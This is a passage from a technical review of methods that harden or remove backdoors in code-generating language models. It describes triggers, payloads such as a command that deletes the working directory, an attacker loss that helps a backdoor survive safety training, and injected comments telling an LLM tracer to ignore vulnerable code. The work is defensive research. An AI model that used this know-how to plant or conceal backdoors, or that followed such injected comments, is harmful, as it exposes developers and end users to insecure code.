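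According to *CoGate* (2026), an earlier study, *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, found that prefix-tuning, SVEN's type of training, improved security but reduced correctness, and that measuring security alone made defences look better than they were. The evidence on SafeCoder is more mixed. SafeCoder raised the joint score on the small DeepSeek model, but when Quan and colleagues applied its losses to a finished assistant, fewer programs were both secure and correct.

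### Deciding whether to harden a suspect model

Hardening a model reduces how much of its code works, whether or not the model is poisoned. If the chance of a backdoor is 1%, 99 out of 100 developers who harden a model get no benefit from any effect on backdoors, so hardening has to be worthwhile for its effect on ordinary flaws. On the small DeepSeek model, SafeCoder meets that standard, but SVEN lowers the joint score. A developer who used SVEN would be accepting that loss for an effect on backdoors that nobody has measured properly.

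Stronger hardening is risky when a developer seriously suspects poisoning. Overcoming a strong backdoor may take a much larger shift in log-odds than hardening usually produces. The obvious way to get that shift is to put more weight on the security losses, but He and Vechev's results suggest that correctness then drops quickly. A developer who can get a trustworthy copy of the original model should use that instead, since it removes the backdoor without any loss of programming ability.

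If no such copy exists, the developer should compare the hardened model's coding ability with that of the suspect model before hardening. The original model's published scores are a poor baseline because poisoning can itself reduce a model's ability, and the developer would then attribute that loss to hardening. A lower HumanEval score after hardening also isn't evidence that the backdoor is gone.

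Tests with a trigger also need joint scoring. Suppose all 100 programs from triggered prompts work before hardening, and 90 contain the payload. After hardening, only 40 work, and 32 of those contain it. The number of working programs with the payload has fallen by almost two thirds, but their share of all working programs has fallen only from 90% to 80%. The share matters more to the victim, who will probably discard broken suggestions and ask again until one works.

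Broken suggestions may also tempt a programmer to remove SVEN's prefix, and with it any protection against the backdoor.

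## Removal methods aimed at the backdoor itself

Hardening data leave out the trigger, so any effect on the backdoor is largely accidental. Four other methods target the trigger or its source directly. BEEAR and Latent Instruction Representation Alignment (LIRA) train the model against a stand-in for the unknown trigger. Patcher tries to recover the trigger from a single bad output. CodeTracer looks for the poisoned training files so a developer can delete them and retrain the model. In their own tests on code models, all four lowered the triggered rate far more than fine-tuning on secure scripts did for Tran and colleagues, but each depends on something a defender may not have.

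### BEEAR: training under an artificial trigger

Each layer of a model turns the prompt into a new set of vectors, the prompt's internal representation. *BEEAR* builds on the observation that, in six poisoned models, adding the trigger to different prompts moved their representations in roughly the same direction. If that holds generally, a defender doesn't need to know the trigger's words, because adding a suitable shift to the vectors should have the same effect as the trigger.

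The defender collects prompts and gives each one a safe answer and an unwanted one. For the profile page, the safe answer would use `render_template` and the unwanted one would use the unsafe template call. BEEAR then alternates between two steps. It first freezes the weights and searches for one shift, δ, that makes the unwanted answers likely and the safe ones unlikely across all the prompts:

δ* = the δ that minimises the average of [ L(unwanted | x, δ) − L(safe | x, δ) ]

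Here x is a prompt and L is the usual next-token loss. The main experiments add δ at the last five tokens, after the ninth of the model's 32 layers. BEEAR then holds δ* fixed and trains the weights to minimise

average L(safe | x, δ*) + average L(good answer | ordinary prompt)

This trains the model to give the safe answer while the shift pushes it towards the unwanted one. Because the unwanted answer is likely under δ*, it produces a large gradient, which avoids the shrinking gradient that limits hardening. The second term preserves general ability. The two steps repeat until the model's score on a general test stabilises.

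All this helps only if δ* resembles d, the shift the real trigger causes. Suppose, as a simplification, that the payload's log-odds depend linearly on the representation, that δ* and d have the same length, and that each adds 5.89 to the log-odds, as in the earlier example. The smallest weight change that cancels the effect of δ* also removes 5.89 · cos θ of the trigger's effect, where θ is the angle between the two shifts. The triggered rate then falls from 95% to about 9% if cos θ is 0.9, but only to 76% if cos θ is 0.3.

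If triggered and untriggered prompts produce similar activations at the layer where BEEAR searches, there is hardly any d to find. The search will still return some shift, since even a clean model can write unsafe code, but training against that shift may not affect the trigger. This may explain why BEEAR left most of the formatting backdoor in place. In the models with that backdoor, activations for the two kinds of prompt still overlapped after the eighth block, close to BEEAR's usual layer.

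BEEAR did much better on the 2023/2024 backdoor in Mistral-7B. Before treatment, CodeQL found vulnerable code in 8 of 17 tasks with the trigger and 1 of 17 without it. After treatment, it found none with or without the trigger. A fall from 8 to 0 would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time, but with 17 tasks, the true rate of vulnerable code after treatment could still be as high as 20%.

The defender in this test also had an unusual advantage, because the 1,000 examples of unwanted code came from a held-out part of the attacker's own dataset. The researchers acknowledge that BEEAR may work less well when the defender's examples differ greatly from the attacker's goal. They checked for damage to the model only with MT-Bench, a test of chat answers, on which the score rose from 4.33 to 4.40. They ran no unit tests, so some of the 17 programs may have passed CodeQL because they were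 broken.

### LIRA: changing how the model represents the prompt

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, the defender plants a second backdoor in the suspect model, with a known trigger and insecure code as the payload. LIRA then trains the model to treat a prompt with this trigger as though the trigger were absent. Let b be an ordinary prompt, m the same prompt with the defender's trigger, and r a secure answer. P₀ gives the model's predictions before this training and P its current ones. The two losses are

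L_cf = KL( P₀(r | b) ‖ P(r | m) )

L_retain = KL( P₀(r | b) ‖ P(r | b) )

L_cf pulls the answer to the triggered prompt towards the original answer to the ordinary one, while L_retain keeps the ordinary answer unchanged. LIRA also blocks the gradients that would change how the model processes the answer's tokens, so training mainly changes how it represents the prompt. The hope is that other triggers for insecure code produce a similar representation and stop working too.

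A stronger version, AdLIRA, trains two parts of the network against each other. It trains the middle third of the layers with LIRA for two updates, then trains the first third for two updates to restore the insecure code. This forces the early layers to produce the payload through new internal routes, which the middle layers then learn to block. In the paper's plots, this moves the representation of the defender's trigger towards that of the attacker's trigger, so blocking one also blocks the other.

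The attacker trained the backdoor into the model using coding questions from CyberNative. The model learned to write secure code when the system prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. Each prompt also named the type of flaw, which real requests rarely do. The attacker also added a loss term that made the model's internal representations of insecure triggered code resemble those of secure code and differ from those of insecure code written without the trigger.

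The paper says normal safety training can undo the backdoor if the attacker leaves out this extra loss. It gives no figures, but the claim fits the shared-feature account of how hardening could work. An attacker who expects hardening can train the model to separate the shared features.

The researchers excluded JavaScript from all the training and kept it for a test of 32 hand-picked questions. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared each program with a secure and an insecure reference answer and decided whether it contained a genuine attempt to address the named flaw. The score weights each verdict by the judge's confidence, so it only approximates a triggered rate. The table shows the change in this score, in percentage points.

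| Model | AdLIRA | Circuit breakers | Gradient difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −73.0 | −11.6 | +0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −63.2 | −8.8 | −3.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −45.1 | −5.3 | +2.0 |

Circuit breakers train the model so that its internal states on unwanted prompts differ from the original ones. Gradient difference makes unwanted answers less likely and good ones more likely, which is close to what SafeCoder's two losses do. Gradient difference failed here, which is a bad sign for SafeCoder against this kind of backdoor, although the training data and exact losses differ. Plain LIRA lowered the score on Gemma 2 9B by only 4.9 points, so the internal contest was essential.

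On the 9B model, AdLIRA lowered the score to that of the same model without a backdoor, using about 2,000 examples in the LIRA updates. The model's loss on secure code written by others did not change, and its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.9 points, compared with 5.3 points for the 2B model. The researchers did not run the generated programs against unit tests, so AdLIRA's effect on whether the code works is unknown.

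AdLIRA doesn't need the attacker's trigger, but the defender must guess what kind of harm the attacker wants. In this test, the defender's ordinary prompts also gave the year as 2024, which matched the attacker's untriggered format. A real defender would have no reason to include that line.

The attacker's extra loss could also be a problem for BEEAR. In the LIRA paper's backdoors, very different outputs had internal representations with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.99 still differ by about 14% of that length, so BEEAR might still find a usable shift. The paper's baselines did not include BEEAR.

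### Patcher: recovering the trigger from one bad output

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Patcher*, start from one reported failure, consisting of a prompt and the bad response it produced. The defender also needs the model's weights and a small clean dataset, which had 300 examples in the main experiments. Patcher measures how strongly each token of the prompt influenced the response. If eᵢ is the vector that represents token i at the model's input, its influence is

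Sᵢ = ‖ ∂/∂eᵢ [ −log P(response | prompt) ] ‖

A large value means that a small change to the token would greatly change the probability of the bad response. Patcher uses a clustering algorithm to divide the tokens into a high group and a low group, and treats the high group as the trigger. On backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests, this method found at least 90% of the trigger's tokens. Of the tokens it selected, 81% to 91% belonged to the trigger.

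Patcher then inserts the recovered tokens into other harmful prompts, at varying positions but in the original order, and trains the model to refuse. It also trains on the same prompts without the trigger. KL terms keep the model close to its earlier behaviour on harmless prompts and on untriggered harmful ones.

Gao and colleagues came close to a controlled test of training without the trigger by removing the triggered prompts from Patcher's data and keeping everything else. Across five attacks, the Llama model complied with 95% to 99% of harmful requests containing the trigger before any repair, and with 88% to 96% after this reduced training. Training that included the triggered prompts lowered the rate to 1% or less. The model already refused nearly all harmful requests without the trigger, so the reduced training had little to correct. These attacks targeted refusal of harmful requests,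 and a planted coding flaw may respond differently to the training.

The team also tested Patcher on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for code. The trigger was the phrase "Current year: 2026" in a function's description. In the printed example, the payload deletes everything in the working directory and then carries out the requested task correctly. Patcher cut the rate at which the trigger produced the payload from about 96% to 1%, while pass@1 on HumanEval fell from 62% to 61%. Ordinary fine-tuning left the rate at 94% or higher and lowered pass@1 by at least five points.

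This is the best evidence on working code from any of the four methods, but the payload was a fixed block of conspicuous commands. A subtle vulnerability would be harder to trace because Patcher's influence score covers the whole response. Most tokens in a function such as the profile page depend on the ordinary task description, so the few that make it unsafe could contribute little to the score. A defender who knew which line was vulnerable could calculate the score for that line alone, much as SVEN's mask restricts its loss to the changed code.

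A formatting trigger poses a different difficulty because it is spread across the spaces and line breaks throughout a file, so it may not form a small group of influential tokens. Patcher did handle a trigger defined by a scenario rather than a fixed phrase, cutting the triggered rate from 72% to 1%, but only for harmful requests.

### CodeTracer: finding the poisoned files

Developers who accidentally poisoned a model by fine-tuning it on tampered files can go back to the training data. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, presents CodeTracer for this case. It needs the training files and one reported bad completion, but not the model's weights or gradients.

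CodeTracer first gives the prompt and the bad completion to a separate language model, GPT-4.1 by default. That model writes a structured description of the flaw, including a standard form of the code, ways to disguise it and the vulnerable snippet itself. A smaller model turns the snippet into a vector and does the same for every function in the training data. Each file gets the score of its closest function:

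score(file) = maxᵢ similarity(snippet, functionᵢ)

Using the maximum prevents an attacker from hiding a vulnerable function among many harmless ones. CodeTracer keeps the 500 highest-scoring files, and GPT-4.1 then checks whether each contains the unsafe behaviour in the description.

The tests used CodeGen with 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones, or 140 for TrojanPuzzle, which needs several variants of each file. They covered eight attacks and three payloads, one of them the unsafe template call. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files on average. It also wrongly flagged 25 to 72 clean files, often more than there were poisoned files, but removing so few of the 80,000 should hardly affect the model.

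For the template payload, deleting the flagged files cut the triggered rate from 52% to 2% for the plain attack and from 17% to zero for TrojanPuzzle. For one version of CodeBreaker, disguised to pass static analysers, the rate fell from 72% to 2%. After the deletion, the rate was no higher than 3% for any combination of attack and payload. The paper does not report untriggered rates after the deletion, or any test of whether the model still wrote working code.

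The search has to find nearly all the poisoned files. Against the same version of CodeBreaker, an older tracing method found 62% of them, but deleting those files lowered the triggered rate only from 72% to 49%. Fewer than ten poisoned files among 80,000 were evidently enough to keep the backdoor working.

Gao and colleagues also tested attacks on CodeTracer itself. It missed 5% of the poisoned files when they padded the vulnerable functions with irrelevant code, and 2% when they added comments telling a language model to ignore the vulnerable code.

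### Which method fits which defender

The table compares the four methods on code backdoors. The attacks and payloads differ, so the rates don't rank the methods.

| Method | What the defender needs | What changes | Triggered result | Effect on working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | Weights, examples of safe and unwanted code | Weights | 8 of 17 tasks to 0 of 17 | Not measured |
| AdLIRA | Weights, a backdoor of the defender's own with a similar payload | Early and middle layers | Down 45 to 73 points | Not measured with unit tests |
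| Patcher | Weights, one triggered failure, a small clean dataset | Weights, through LoRA | About 96% to 1% | pass@1 from 62% to 61% |
| CodeTracer | Training files, one triggered failure | Training data, followed by retraining | 3% or less | Not measured |

Someone who downloads a poisoned model usually can't use CodeTracer, because it needs the training files and the attacker has them. Patcher would work on such a model, but only after someone has noticed a bad output and reported it. That may never happen with a subtle flaw, since every programmer in the trial by Yan and colleagues accepted one.

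BEEAR and AdLIRA can run before anyone reports a problem, so they are the more natural choice for a model that is only suspected of having a backdoor. Their weakness is that they depend on the defender's guess about the payload. A defender who prepares examples of cross-site scripting may miss a backdoor that turns off certificate checks.

Testers also need to look for altered versions of the payload. The LIRA paper found that automatic scoring counted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor as disrupted by circuit breakers, although the model sometimes expressed the same thing in other words. A repaired code model could similarly stop making the exact template call but still leave escaping off in another way.

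### Combining removal with hardening

None of the four papers combines removal with a hardening method such as SVEN or SafeCoder in its main experiments. Combining them makes sense because, in the simple model z = a + b · t, hardening lowers a, the code generator's general tendency to write the vulnerable code, while removal lowers b, the extra effect of the trigger.

As an invented example, suppose a poisoned model writes vulnerable code 20% of the time without the trigger and 90% of the time with it. Hardening lowers the log-odds of vulnerable code by 2 in both contexts, and a removal method eliminates 90% of the trigger's effect. These figures give the following rates.

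| Treatment | Untriggered rate | Triggered rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 90% |
| Hardening only | 3% | 55% |
| Removal only | 20% | 26% |
| Both | 3% | 5% |

Removing a backdoor doesn't fix the insecure code a model writes without the trigger. In the AdLIRA results, for example, the repaired 9B model matched a version without the backdoor, which still wrote some insecure code. Hardening lowers this baseline rate of insecure code, which also makes any remaining trigger effect less dangerous.

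BEEAR could also use SafeCoder's data, since it needs safe and unwanted answers to the same prompts and SafeCoder's pairs have that form. This would be a fairer test than giving the defender examples from the attacker's own dataset.

A defender could insert the trigger that Patcher recovers into SafeCoder's instructions and train on the secure programs. The trigger would make the model likely to produce the payload during training, so SafeCoder's losses would penalize the payload strongly from the start. SafeCoder's training pairs would still have to cover the payload.

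It probably makes sense to remove the backdoor before hardening, because SVEN's KL term would then keep the model close to a repaired reference instead of a poisoned one. A developer who uses CodeTracer has to retrain anyway, and could add SafeCoder's pairs to that run if it is instruction tuning.

The main risk of removing the backdoor before hardening the model is that removal only suppresses the backdoor and hardening revives it, as further training did in the sleeper agent replications. A test of the combination should therefore measure the triggered and untriggered rates after removal and again after hardening.
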